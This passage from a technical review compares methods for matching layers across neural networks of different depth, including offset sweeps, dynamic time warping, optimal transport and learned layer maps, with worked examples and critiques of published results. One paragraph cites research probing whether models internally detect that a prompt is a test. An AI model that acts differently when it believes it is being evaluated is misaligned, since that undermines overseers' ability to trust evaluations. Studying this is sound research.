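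The choice of text is a more serious limit, because a lookup handles named entities best and the offset could be smaller on other material. The analysis also lacks a comparison between two baselines trained from different random starting weights, which would show how far the estimated index deviates from the diagonal when neither model has a memory. The logit lens results give some independent support, since the early layers of the Engram models produced predictions closer to the final ones than the baseline's early layers did.

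*Lngram* (2026) reports a smaller shift for a related memory that works on the model's internal vectors. Most layers matched a deeper layer of the baseline, and for several middle layers the shift was about two or three layers. The shift was largest in the middle, so one constant offset would describe this pair of models poorly, even though the network was not stretched.

### Sliding one depth profile along another

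Instead of a similarity matrix, some studies have only a depth profile for each model, such as the accuracy of a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) at every layer. Sliding one model's profile along the other's in the same way finds the shift with the highest correlation. This is lagged cross-correlation, and it gives much weaker evidence that layers match, because a profile reduces each layer to one number and two layers can have the same probe accuracy without having anything else in common.

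Profiles with a single peak are especially easy to align. If one curve peaks at layer p and the other at layer q, a shift of q − p layers lines up the peaks, whatever the curves measure. Both curves then rise before the shared peak and fall after it. If each curve is also symmetric about its peak, layers closer to the peak have higher values in both curves, which guarantees a positive correlation. Lopsided curves may not correlate positively.

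Suppose, in another invented example, that a probe for plural nouns in a 6-layer model has accuracies of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. A probe for French text in an unrelated 8-layer model has accuracies of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The two profiles have a correlation of −0.49 when compared at equal layer numbers. Shifting the second profile two layers earlier raises the correlation to 0.98, although the probes detect different things.

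A shift between profiles is more informative when both measure the same property on the same inputs, but it can still be hard to interpret. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a prompt came from a test or from normal use. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the best probe was at relative depth 0.885 in the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.976 in the 9-billion model and 0.304 in the 27-billion model. Aligning the peaks of the two larger models would require shifting one profile by about two thirds of the network. Only about a third of each profile would then overlap, so a sweep with a minimum overlap of one half would not include that shift.

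The paper interprets the early peak as a sign that this information is most accessible much earlier in the larger model. That may be right, but we can't tell from a peak's position how far it rises above the rest of the curve. If a probe does almost equally well at many depths, a tiny change in accuracy can move the peak from one end of the network to the other.

Many profiles also have more than one peak. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) measured how well the residual stream separates texts that differ in one of seven concepts, including negation, sentiment and causation, and often found several peaks in the curves from 35 models. A single shift can align one peak in each of two such curves and leave the others mismatched, and which peaks it aligns may depend on small differences in height. Henry leaves open whether concepts line up at matching depths across architectures,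 and the second version of the paper retracts some claims from the first.

### Choosing each layer's best match independently

A researcher can avoid assuming any offset or stretch by choosing the highest score in each row of the similarity matrix. In the example, this matches A1 to B1, A2 to B3, A3 to B5 and A4 to B6, with an average score of 0.750. No rule that gives each layer of A one partner can have a higher average, because this method takes the largest entry in every row. Since it could not have scored lower than the proportional rule, which averaged 0.725, its advantage is not in itself evidence of anything.

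Because each row chooses separately, the matches may not form a sensible sequence:

- **They can cross.** If the score of A3 and B2 were 0.75 instead of 0.30, A3 would match B2 while A2 still matched B3. The average would rise to 0.763, but the later layer of A would now have the earlier partner.
- **They can collide.** If the score of A2 and B1 were 0.75, both A1 and A2 would match B1.
- **They can leave layers unused.** B2 and B4 have no partner even in the original matrix.

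The result also depends on whether we match each layer of B to its best layer in A or the reverse. The best match for B4 is A3, but the best match for A3 is B5. B2 and B5 have no unique best match, since B2 scores 0.60 with both A1 and A2, and B5 scores 0.70 with both A3 and A4.

Independent matching has an important advantage over methods that can only produce ordered matches. Because it doesn't force the matches into order, an orderly result is informative. Wolfram and Schein chose the best match for each layer separately, and the matches still fell at roughly proportional depths.

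### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping finds the best match that keeps the layers in order. Engineers developed it for speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different and uneven speeds. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) distinguishes it from rescaling time by one global factor, because dynamic time warping can stretch some parts of a sequence more than others. It can therefore follow a bent band in the similarity matrix, which neither an offset nor matching by equal relative depth can do.

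The method finds the path with the lowest total cost from the top left cell of the matrix to the bottom right. *NeuralWarp* (Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme, 2019) sets out the standard form, in which each step moves one cell down, right, or diagonally down and right, so the path never goes back or skips a row or column. For layers, a natural cost for visiting a cell is c(i, j) = 1 − S(i, j).

Trying every path would take too long for deep models. Dynamic programming avoids this by finding the cheapest way to reach each cell from the cells before it. If D(i, j) is the lowest cost of any path from the first cell to cell (i, j), then

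D(i, j) = c(i, j) + min{ D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1) }

with D(1, 1) = c(1, 1), and with the minimum taken only over cells that exist. In the invented example, D(2, 3) is the cost of the cell itself, 0.30, plus the smallest of 1.20 (from above), 0.60 (from the left) and 0.60 (from the diagonal), which makes 0.90. Filling in the whole table gives:

| D | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
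|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 2.70 | 3.50 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 2.10 | 2.90 |
| A3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| A4 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 1.90 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The last cell contains the minimum cost, 1.80. To recover the path, one works backwards from that cell, moving each time to the neighbour that supplied the minimum. Cell (4, 6) has two such neighbours, (3, 5) and (4, 5), and cell (2, 3) also has two, so four paths tie, each with six pairs. All four pair A1 with B1, A2 with B3, A3 with B4 and A4 with B6. They differ only in how they match B2 and B5, the two layers of B that had no unique best match. B2 goes with A1 or A2, and B5 goes with A3 or A4.

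Exact ties are rare with real scores, but near ties are not, and a program that prints only one path hides them. The extreme case is a matrix in which every cell has the same score. Ten six-pair paths would tie in a 4 × 6 matrix of this kind, and almost ten trillion paths of the shortest length would tie in a 28 × 48 one, but the program would still return a single path as the alignment.

The average similarity along the best path is 0.70, below the 0.750 of independent matching, because dynamic time warping must match all six layers of B, including B2 and B4, which independent matching left out. The lower average therefore doesn't make the path a worse description of the models. Keeping the matches in order also makes the method less sensitive to a single odd score. Raising the score of A3 and B2 to 0.75 makes the independent matches cross, but it doesn't change the minimum cost or the four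 best paths.

The same requirement is a weakness if one model really does perform two operations in the opposite order. The path can't match both operations, and the output won't show that it missed a match. Because the end points are fixed, the path must also pair B's first two layers with some layer of A, even if they do something A never does. Grabocka and Schmidt-Thieme make the same criticism for time series, where the method can't leave out an irrelevant segment. A researcher who expects extra layers at one end should either let the path start and finish elsewhere or use an offset sweep, which drops unmatched layers automatically.

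### Aligning layers in order to merge models

The clearest practical use of ordered layer matching is in model merging, which combines the weights of two trained networks into one. Most merging methods pair layers by position, first with first, second with second, and so on, so they need a layer map to handle networks of different depth.

*On Cross-Layer Alignment for Model Fusion of Heterogeneous Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) shows how matching layers by number can go wrong. VGG11 and VGG13 are image classifiers from the same family, but the second convolutional layer has 128 channels and a 112 × 112 input in VGG11, compared with 64 channels and a 224 × 224 input in VGG13. Fusing the networks by layer number would therefore combine weights from different stages of processing.

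Their solution gives every hidden layer of the shallower network its own partner in the deeper one. The partners must keep their order, the first hidden layers must match each other, and so must the last. Among all such maps, the algorithm chooses the one with the lowest total of 1 − CKA. With A as the shallower model and T(i, j) as the lowest cost of matching A's first i layers within B's first j layers, the recurrence is

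T(i, j) = min{ T(i, j − 1), T(i − 1, j − 1) + c(i, j) }

The first option leaves layer j of B without a partner, and the second pairs it with layer i of A. Unlike dynamic time warping, this method can skip layers of the deeper model but cannot give one layer two partners. In the invented example it selects B1, B3, B5 and B6, the same layers as independent matching, because those matches were already in order. Nguyen and colleagues also use the architecture to restrict the search. In the VGG networks, for example, they match layers only within the five groups separated by pooling layers. They acknowledge that the best map may not be unique and use whichever one the backward pass finds.

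To handle the unmatched layers when merging the networks, Nguyen and colleagues either give the shallower network new layers that initially pass their input on unchanged, or combine the deeper network's extra layers with their neighbours.

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging*, divide the deeper network into consecutive segments, one for each layer of the shallower network. One of their two methods for choosing the segments, segment-wise model alignment (SMA), maximises the total CKA between the last layer of each segment and the corresponding layer of the shallower network. Its recurrence is essentially that of Nguyen and colleagues, except that it maximises a similarity instead of minimising a cost. In the invented example, the segments would be B1, B2–B3, B4–B5 and B6. The total leaves out the scores of B2 and B4 because neither layer ends a segment.

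Layer-wise model alignment (LMA) counts every layer in a segment toward the total similarity. By that total alone, the example has four equally good divisions, each with a total of 4.20 over six layers. They contain the same pairs as the four warping paths. LMA amounts to dynamic time warping in which each layer of the deeper model must have exactly one partner.

To test the methods, Xu and colleagues split the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100 into two halves and trained one network on each. They then merged a ResNet50 with the shallower ResNet26 and measured accuracy over all 100 classes. Each original network scored about 41%, since it had never seen half of the classes. With a merging method that combines the most similar neurons, SMA reached 55.8% and LMA 56.0%. Merging two networks of equal depth reached 55.5%, so the difference in depth did not lower accuracy here.

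The same merging method did less well in other tests. For VGG13 and VGG19 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset, it reached 70.2% with SMA and 70.4% with LMA, compared with 73.2% for networks of equal depth. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, merging ResNet50 with ResNet34 gave less than 33%, worse than either original network.

LMA beat SMA in all of these comparisons, but usually by less than one percentage point. Xu and colleagues also report that the mean similarity between matched layers of ResNet50 and ResNet26 was 89.69% with LMA and 88.24% with SMA, and take this as further evidence that LMA aligns the networks better. That argument is close to circular, since LMA maximises the sum of those similarities. Accuracy after merging is a better test because the search did not optimise it. But the results include no layer map chosen by relative depth, so we can't tell how much either search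 improves on that simple rule.

Xu and colleagues lengthened some 12-layer BERT models to 17 layers by repeating even-numbered layers. They then fine-tuned the models and merged each lengthened model with an ordinary one. Because they knew which layers were copies, they could have tested the alignment itself by checking whether LMA groups each copy with its original. The published results cover only the performance of the merged models, which was similar to that of merged models of equal depth.

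### Comparing a layer with a window of layers

All of these methods treat a layer as a single unit. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider what happens if the neurons of one layer have counterparts at several depths in a deeper network. For example, half of the neurons in A2 might have counterparts in B2 and the other half in B3. Neither layer of B would then match A2 very well, although together they would contain counterparts of all its neurons.

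Yamins and Nayebi therefore compare layer a of the shallower network with a window I(a) of nearby layers in the deeper one. Their score is the largest share of neurons in layer a that can each be matched to a different neuron in the window. Matched neurons must respond identically to every input, except that some types of neuron may differ by a constant scale factor.

They prove that under certain conditions every relevant neuron has such a counterpart. The argument is easiest to follow for ReLU neurons, which output zero until their input becomes positive. Each one puts a crease in the network's function at the inputs where it switches on. Suppose an exact linear map (plus a constant) links the two networks at the start of a block of layers, and another links them at the end. Such maps cannot remove a crease, so every crease A produces within the block must also appear in B. If the window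 contains the neurons that produce those creases in B, they match the neurons in A.

One obstacle is that several neurons of B might each produce part of a crease that a single neuron of A produces. Yamins and Nayebi argue that this requires coincidences that almost never occur in ordinary networks, though they are less confident about architectures that tie groups of neurons together. They also assume that training does not lead networks towards these exceptional cases, and leave that assumption for future work.

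The result has not been tested experimentally. The window theorem covers exact matches, but real networks match only approximately. It also concerns individual neurons, whereas most comparisons of language models use the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi find that the axes of the residual stream need not correspond between models, even when a linear map links the two streams.

The theorem does not provide a way to find the window either. The whole block of B always qualifies, but a match within it gives no information about depth. A narrower window is useful only if it contains the right layers, and researchers would need other evidence to choose it. They could use dynamic time warping to find candidates. In the invented example, the four tied paths together link A1 to B1–B2, A2 to B2–B3, A3 to B4–B5 and A4 to B5–B6, so B2 and B5 would each belong to two windows.

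## Matching one layer to several

Soft layer maps estimate from data which window of layers in one model matches a given layer in the other, which Yamins and Nayebi's theorem does not specify. A soft layer map is a table of non-negative weights with a row for each layer of model A and a column for each layer of model B. Each weight is the share that a layer of B contributes to the match for a layer of A. The fixed rules are special cases in which every row has a single non-zero weight.

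A layer of a shallow model might match a band of layers in a deep one for several reasons, and the resulting similarity maps can look the same. If the deep model makes the same changes to the residual stream in smaller steps, the shallow model's state after layer 5, for example, may lie between the deep model's states after layers 8 and 9. The deep model may also spread across several layers what the shallow model computes in one, and erase some of it along the way, so that none of its layers contains everything. Or, because residual streams change slowly, the layers in the band may be near copies of one another, so a shallow layer that resembles one of them resembles them all.

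### Multi-level optimal transport

Optimal transport is the problem of moving goods from a set of sources to a set of destinations at the lowest total cost. In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla solve it twice, once for neurons and once for layers. Other papers call the method hierarchical optimal transport. It has four steps:

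1. **Match the neurons.** Take layer i of A and layer j of B. The cost of pairing two neurons is 1 minus the correlation between their activations over the inputs. The neurons of each layer share a total weight of 1 equally, and the algorithm finds the cheapest way, Q(i, j), to move all the weight from one layer's neurons to the other's. If the layers are equally wide, each neuron gets one partner. If they are not, some neurons divide their weight among several partners.
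2. **Build the layer cost matrix.** The lowest total cost from step 1 becomes the entry C(i, j). Repeating this for every pair of layers fills the matrix.
3. **Find the transport plan.** The plan P is the soft layer map. It minimises the sum of P(i, j) · C(i, j) over all cells, while each row of P must add up to 1/L(A) and each column to 1/L(B).
4. **Reconstruct held-out activations.** For inputs that played no part in the fit, the method predicts layer i of A from a blend of B's layers:

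X̂(i) = L(A) · Σ P(i, j) · Y(j) · Q(i, j)ᵀ, summed over all layers j of B

Here Y(j) is the activation matrix of layer j, and the factor L(A) makes the weights in each row add up to 1. The final score is the correlation between each neuron's predicted and actual activations, averaged over neurons and layers.

The example from the offset sweeps, with 4 layers in A and 6 in B, shows what the constraints in step 3 do. With 1 − S as the layer cost, each layer of A has 3/12 of the weight to give out and each layer of B must receive 2/12. The cheapest plan is:

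| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | B6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 2/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0 | 1/12 | 2/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/12 | 1/12 | 0 |
| A4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 | 2/12 |

The transport plan links the same layers as the four tied warping paths combined. Dynamic time warping had to match B2 with either A1 or A2, but the transport plan divides it equally between them. Swapping the two models only transposes the plan, whereas it can change a set of independent best matches. Like independent matching, the transport plan doesn't require matches to be in order, so an orderly plan is evidence that the layers correspond in order.

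One drawback of the constraints is that every layer must take part, even one with no counterpart. Suppose B4 did something that A never does and scored only 0.10 with every layer of A. B4 would still have to receive its 2/12, and in every optimal plan at least a third of A3's weight would go to it. The plan would look much the same as before, so a reader would have to check the cost matrix to see that the match was poor.

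If the two models have the same number of layers, the optimal plan is one-to-one, apart from ties. It can match layers out of order, but it can't match one layer to several, even if one 24-layer model takes three layers to do what another 24-layer model does in one.

When two models differ in depth, the constraints force each layer of the shallower one to spread its weight over at least two layers of the deeper one. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and Llama-3.2-3B has 28, so each layer of the smaller model must give out 1/16 of the total weight, while each layer of the larger can accept only 1/28. This spreading would occur between any two models of these depths, related or not, although Shah and Khosla present it as a discovery about how deeper models distribute their computation. The constraints do not guarantee that the receiving layers are consecutive and in the same order as the layers they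 match, but in the language models they mostly were.

### A random plan reconstructs almost as well

To test the method on language models, Shah and Khosla ran 2,552 short prompts through four models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens. They fitted the plans on 80% of the prompts and measured reconstruction on the rest. They compared the full plan with three alternatives. One chooses the best-matching partner for each layer independently. Another keeps only each layer's most heavily weighted partner in the plan. The last shuffles the plan's rows, so that each layer receives another layer's weights, but leaves the neuron matching within each pair of layers intact.

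| Models | Full plan | Shuffled plan | Plan's top layer only | Independent best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Llama 3B | 0.558 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.505 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Qwen 3B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.467 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 1B | 0.522 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.511 |
| Qwen 0.5B, Llama 3B | 0.531 | 0.513 | 0.498 | 0.524 |
| Llama 1B, Qwen 3B | 0.432 | 0.411 | 0.345 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3B, Qwen 3B | 0.383 | 0.374 | 0.338 | 0.346 |

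The full plan has the highest score in every row, but the shuffled plan scores nearly as high. The shuffled plan beats independent matching in four of the six pairs, and it beats the single layer that the correct plan weights most heavily in five. So a blend of the wrong layers usually reconstructs a layer better than the best single layer does.

Shah and Khosla expected the shuffled plan to do fairly well, since it still finds the best neuron matches between whichever layers it pairs. That explains why its score is high, but not why it beats independent matching, which has the same neuron matching and a better layer. The likely reason is that blending layers reduces noise. Suppose two layers each predict a neuron with a correlation of 0.50, and their predictions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.60 with each other. The average of their predictions then has a correlation of 0.56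 with the neuron, because some of their errors cancel. The table fits this explanation, since the shuffled plan scores lower than independent matching only when Qwen-2.5-0.5B is compared with the two Llama models. Qwen-2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, so the constraints require the least blending in those two comparisons.

Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence here that the layers correspond. Only the gap between the full plan's score and the shuffled plan's score depends on using the right layers, and it ranges from 0.009 to 0.048. The language-model scores have no error estimates, so it isn't clear that the smallest gaps would remain under a different shuffle.

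The layers mattered more when the same test was run on brain data. Shah and Khosla used scans of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 pictures, and treated seven regions of the visual cortex as layers. For subjects A and B, the full plan scored 0.244 and the shuffled plan scored 0.135. Since every brain has the same seven regions, the plans are one-to-one and blending can't help. Visual regions may also differ from one another more than neighbouring transformer layers do. The full plan matched each region to its counterpart in the other person, although independent matching reconstructed the scans equally well.

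The order of the matches is better evidence than reconstruction. To measure it, Shah and Khosla rescale both models' depths to run from 0 to 1, average the distance between matched layers, weighted by the transport plan, and subtract the result from 1. A perfect diagonal therefore scores 1. The transport plans for language models scored between 0.83 and 0.96, and independent matching scored between 0.59 and 0.93.

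Part of that difference comes from the constraints. A plan that spreads its weight evenly over all cells scores about 0.65, but independent matching can score as low as 0.50 if every layer picks the same end layer of the other model. The column constraint prevents this, so even a meaningless plan would tend to look more orderly than a bad set of independent matches. Still, all six language-model plans score well above 0.65, and nothing in the method directly favours the diagonal.

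Shah and Khosla also fitted an ordinary linear map between each pair of layers and kept the best one. These maps reconstructed all six language-model pairs much better than transport did (0.737 against 0.558 for the two Llama models), but the best-predicting layers formed no clear diagonal. Csordás and colleagues did find a diagonal with linear maps between two Qwen models. The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. A layer of Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 neurons, more than the roughly 2,040 prompts available for fitting, so even mismatched layers could fit well.

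### Allowing rotation

Matching neurons one by one assumes that the axes of the two layers correspond, which need not be true of residual streams. If one stream is a rotated copy of the other, their CKA is still 1, but a neuron in one may have no close match in the other. For the four points in the earlier CKA example, a 45-degree rotation lowers the best correlation between an old axis and a new one to 0.71. With thousands of axes, the best correlation can fall much further.

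Shah and Khosla therefore built a second version that includes a rotation for each pair of layers. It alternates between matching the neurons with the rotation fixed and finding the best rotation with the matches fixed. The remaining squared error is the layer cost.

They tested it on ten pairs of image transformers from two families, DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, using 20,000 photographs. For ViT-MAE Base and ViT-MAE Huge, the reconstruction score rose from 0.149 to 0.788. The other nine pairs also improved, and all ten final scores were between 0.580 and 0.850. The initial 0.149 was low mainly because individual neurons had to match, not because the two models had little in common. Independent matching without rotation scored 0.417 for the same two models, so forcing every layer to take part had made the result worse.

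With rotation allowed, a single well-chosen layer achieves most of the score of a blend of several, which weakens the case for matching one layer to several. When Shah and Khosla kept only the plan's highest-weighted layer for each layer of ViT-MAE Base, the score was still 0.760. Across the ten pairs, the full blend scored at most 0.07 higher than the single layer, and in one pair it scored slightly lower.

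Better reconstruction did not improve the order in most cases either. Allowing rotation raised the diagonal score from 0.60 to 0.91 for the pair ViT-MAE Base and DINOv2 Giant, and it raised the score for two other pairs. For six pairs the score fell, usually by a few hundredths.

The published comparisons for the rotated version leave out the shuffled plan. That baseline would be especially useful here, because a rotation can adapt a wrong layer to the target as well as a right one. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 0.788 depends on the choice of layers.

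Rotation required too much computation to run on the full language models. The computation needed for neuron matching alone grows faster than the cube of a layer's width. Shah and Khosla did apply rotation to one pair, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, after randomly discarding some of Llama's neurons. With a tenth of Llama's neurons left, the score was almost 0.5, close to the 0.522 that the unrotated method achieves with all of them. The unrotated scores for language models therefore probably understate how similar their layers are.

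### Learning the weights

Instead of deriving a layer map from a cost matrix, one can train a network to produce it. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, do this with a method named MATCHA, which predicts all of one model's layers (the target) from all of another's (the source). Their practical aim is to let a probe built for one model work on another. The method borrows attention, the mechanism with which a transformer decides how much each earlier token should contribute to the current one, and applies it to layers:

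1. Run a prompt through the source model and keep the last token's vector at every layer.
2. Multiply each source layer's vector by a learned matrix. The result is that layer's key, and it changes with the prompt.
3. Give every target layer a learned vector of the same length, its query. The query is the same for every prompt, because the target's activations are not available when the map is in use.
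4. Take the dot product of each query with each key and turn the results into weights with a softmax, which makes them positive and makes each target layer's weights add up to 1:

w(t, s) = exp(q(t) · k(s) / √d) / Σ exp(q(t) · k(s′) / √d), summed over all source layers s′

5. For each target layer, average the source vectors using these weights.
6. Convert the average into the target's activation space with a linear map and a small nonlinear correction, the same for all layers.

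In the formula, d is the length of the queries and keys. If a query's scaled dot products with three source layers are 2, 3 and 2, and all the others are very low, the weights are about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Training adjusts the queries, the keys and the conversion in step 6 together to minimize the squared error over all target layers. Unlike a transport plan, the weights have no column constraint, so a source layer that doesn't help reduce the error can have almost no weight for any target layer.

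Sudakov and colleagues trained a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models. The models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and have 16 to 36 layers. The training set contained only about 1,000 prompts. On 300 test prompts, they measured Recall@1, the share of prompts for which the predicted activations are closer to the target model's real activations for that prompt than to those for any other. Guessing scores about 0.003. To isolate the effect of the layer map, they also trained versions of the same network with fixed weights in place of the learned ones.

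| Direction | Ordered pairs | Learned weights | Equal relative depth | CKA-derived weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth | 6 | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.544 |
| Deeper to shallower | 18 | 0.847 | 0.757 | 0.634 |
| Shallower to deeper | 18 | 0.808 | 0.686 | 0.567 |

The learned weights did best in every group, and their advantage over equal relative depth was largest when the models came from different families. The six pairs in the first row, which Sudakov and colleagues describe as comparable in size, all connect models with 28 layers, so they don't test differences in depth. For these pairs, equal relative depth and counting back from the output both match layers with the same number, yet the first scored 0.727 and the second 0.716. Two versions with the same layer map can therefore differ by about 0.01 because of training settings alone.

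The low scores for CKA may result from how the experiment used it, rather than from CKA picking the wrong layers. The experiment computed the weights with a softmax over each target layer's CKA scores, and the description mentions no rescaling. CKA ranges from 0 to 1, so without rescaling no source layer could have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Even a layer with a CKA of 1, alongside 27 layers with a CKA of 0, would receive only 9% of the total weight. The map would blend almost the whole network for every target layer, however well CKA ranked the layers.

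An adapted form of multi-level optimal transport did far worse, with Recall@1 between 0.030 and 0.041. Recall@1 probably puts this method at a disadvantage, because the measure uses squared distances, which depend on the scale of the predictions, while transport matches neurons by correlation and ignores scale.

### Correspondence or redundancy?

Averaged over prompts, the learned maps put much of their weight near the line of equal relative depth, and each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When the models differ in depth, the band tends to curve away from the line in the middle of the network. Maps involving Gemma are less clear. The softmax would allow any pattern, so the matched layers' approximate order is good evidence that position in the network matters.

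The width of the band is harder to interpret. Suppose the vector after source layer 10 lies close to the midpoint of the vectors after layers 9 and 11. Putting all the weight on layer 10 then gives nearly the same result as putting half on layer 9 and half on layer 11, so the trained weights can depend on the random starting point. A wide band may also help because averaging cancels errors, as it did for the shuffled transport plans.

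Sudakov and colleagues argue that each target layer corresponds to several source layers. When they restricted each target layer to the source layer with the highest weight, every retrieval measure fell substantially. Allowing a few source layers gave better results, and the full map gave the best. However, they seem to have cut down the maps after training. The conversion in step 6 had learned to work on blends of layers, so retrieval would probably have worsened with a single layer's vector even if that layer contained all the necessary information. The relative-depth version, which was trained with one source layer from the start, shows that a single layer can support a Recall@1 of about 0.7.

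Sudakov and colleagues also trained a version whose weights can blend any source layers but stay the same for every prompt, and its results are more damaging to the argument. Its average Recall@1 over the 42 pairs was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the relative-depth rule and 0.83 for the full method. If blending several layers were the main source of the improvement, the fixed blend should have beaten the relative-depth rule, which uses only one layer. The gain seems to depend on letting the weights change with the prompt. Sudakov and colleagues take this as a sign that the correspondence between layers may vary between inputs.

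Some evidence counts against that reading. They also averaged the trained prompt-dependent network's layer map over a set of validation prompts and used the average for every test prompt. This fixed map gave the lowest squared error of all the methods in 21 of the 42 pairs. In those pairs, the best layers seem to hardly vary with the prompt, and the version with fixed weights may have done poorly because good weights are hard to learn directly.

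In other pairs, the averaged map predicted poorly. From Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-2-2B, its error was 26.9, compared with 7.5 when the weights could change. But the version trained with fixed weights had an error of only 7.3, so a constant map could work for this pair too. Different training procedures therefore produce different layer maps that predict about equally well, as expected if many combinations of neighbouring layers are interchangeable.

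The shared conversion step may also make blending seem more necessary than it is. If the right rotation between the models differs from layer to layer, a single conversion can't fit every layer, and blending might compensate. Command-V, an earlier method that Sudakov and colleagues used for comparison, fits a separate linear map to each target layer from one source layer at the same relative depth. With so few training prompts, its squared errors were often very large, but it had the highest Recall@1 in seven of the 42 pairs and reached 0.904 from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B.

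A random baseline like the one for optimal transport would help settle the question. One could train the network with bands of the same width in the wrong places, and again with a single source layer chosen from the data. If a misplaced band did nearly as well as the learned one, the weights would mostly reflect redundancy. Comparing the maps from repeated training runs would show how well the data determine the weights.

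### Predicting the match from the weights

All of these methods need activations from both models. Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, ask whether the weights and architecture alone are enough to predict which layers are similar. They represent each layer as a graph of the operations and weights that lead up to it, leaving out later ones because they can't affect that layer's output. They train a separate neural network to convert each graph into a short vector. The distance between two vectors is the predicted dissimilarity of the two layers.

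The training targets are ordinary similarity scores, including CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score, measured on pairs of layers from many trained models. After training, the predictor can compare new models without running them. Reordering a layer's neurons only relabels the graph's nodes, so the predictor treats a permuted network as the same network.

Lin and colleagues compared ResNet56 with ResNet20, two image classifiers with the same general design but different depths. They took 27 positions in the deeper network and nine in the shallower one, and predicted the CKA of every pair. The predicted scores formed a band that ran in order from the early layers to the late ones, with several consecutive layers of ResNet56 sharing the same or neighbouring counterparts in ResNet20. Soft maps show the same many-to-one pattern, but here it comes from predicted similarity scores, with no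 requirement that every layer take part.

Lin and colleagues offer the example as a qualitative one, and it is fairly easy. One network has 27 positions and the other nine, so matching layers by relative depth alone would produce a three-to-one band. A predictor that only estimated how far through the network each layer lies could produce a similar picture without using the trained weights. Their larger tests partly address this. On groups of small image classifiers, they compared the method with several others, including one that uses only architectural facts such as the number of preceding operations. Among the methods that describe each layer separately, theirs ranked pairs of layers most accurately in three of four settings. A variant that processes both layers together did better still, but it must repeat the computation for every pair. Showing the architecture-only predictor's band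 for ResNet56 and ResNet20 would reveal how much of the pattern in the example depends on what the two networks learned.

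## Shifts in token position, training step and brain response time

The methods so far treat depth as if it were time. Models can also be shifted relative to each other in token position or training step, and a model can be shifted relative to a brain in response time, measured in milliseconds after a word. A similarity matrix fixes each of these shifts, usually at zero. If the true shift is different, every value in the matrix may be low, and no search over layers will find the match.

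### Token position

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) found a one-token shift between two small language models, Pythia-160M (12 layers) and Mamba-130M (24 layers). Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset. Pythia is a transformer, while Mamba carries information about earlier text forward in a running state. Before each state update, a short convolution mixes the current token's vector with those of the few tokens before it.

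The shift appeared in a copying task. If token B follows token A early in a sequence, a model can predict B when A appears again. In a transformer, units called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens. One head copies information about A to B's position. When A reappears, another head finds that position and retrieves B.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find where Mamba does this. Path patching replaces one internal value with the value it takes on an altered input, then measures the effect on the output. Most of the effect came from the running state of the 18th layer (layer 17 in the paper, which counts from 0). They then replaced the convolution's output in that layer at one token position at a time. The ranges below cover five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens.

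| Position of the replaced value | Change in the model's score for B |
|---|---|
| First A | 0.0 |
| B | −0.01 to 0.0 |
| One token after B | −16.8 to −9.1 |
| Two tokens after B | −0.3 to +0.5 |

The convolution collects A and B from their own positions, but it passes them to the state only when the next token arrives. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They saw the same delay in a second task, in which the model must identify which of two named people receives an object. Mamba could in principle store the information immediately, and the researchers do not know why it doesn't.

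Suppose a researcher compares Pythia's residual stream at B, which already includes information about A, with the convolution output of every Mamba layer at B. In the Mamba layer that matters most for this task, the pair appears one token later, so a sweep that only compares activations at B would miss it. Computing a separate similarity matrix for each token shift τ solves this, with each matrix comparing layer i of one model at token p with layer j of the other at token p + τ.

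Much of the information in the two residual streams does match at zero shift. Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's vector into thousands of features, few of them active at once. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. The best correlation averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds. Mamba has twice as many layers to search, which may raise the Mamba average slightly. Features from Pythia's layer l mostly matched features near Mamba's layer 2l, which is at the same relative depth.

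However, this comparison always paired activity at the same token. If a Mamba feature was active only on single tokens, always one token after its Pythia counterpart, the correlation between the two would have been near zero. Wang and colleagues found that most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning, but some of these weak matches could be features that respond one token later. Repeating the search with a shift of one token would show how many of them are.

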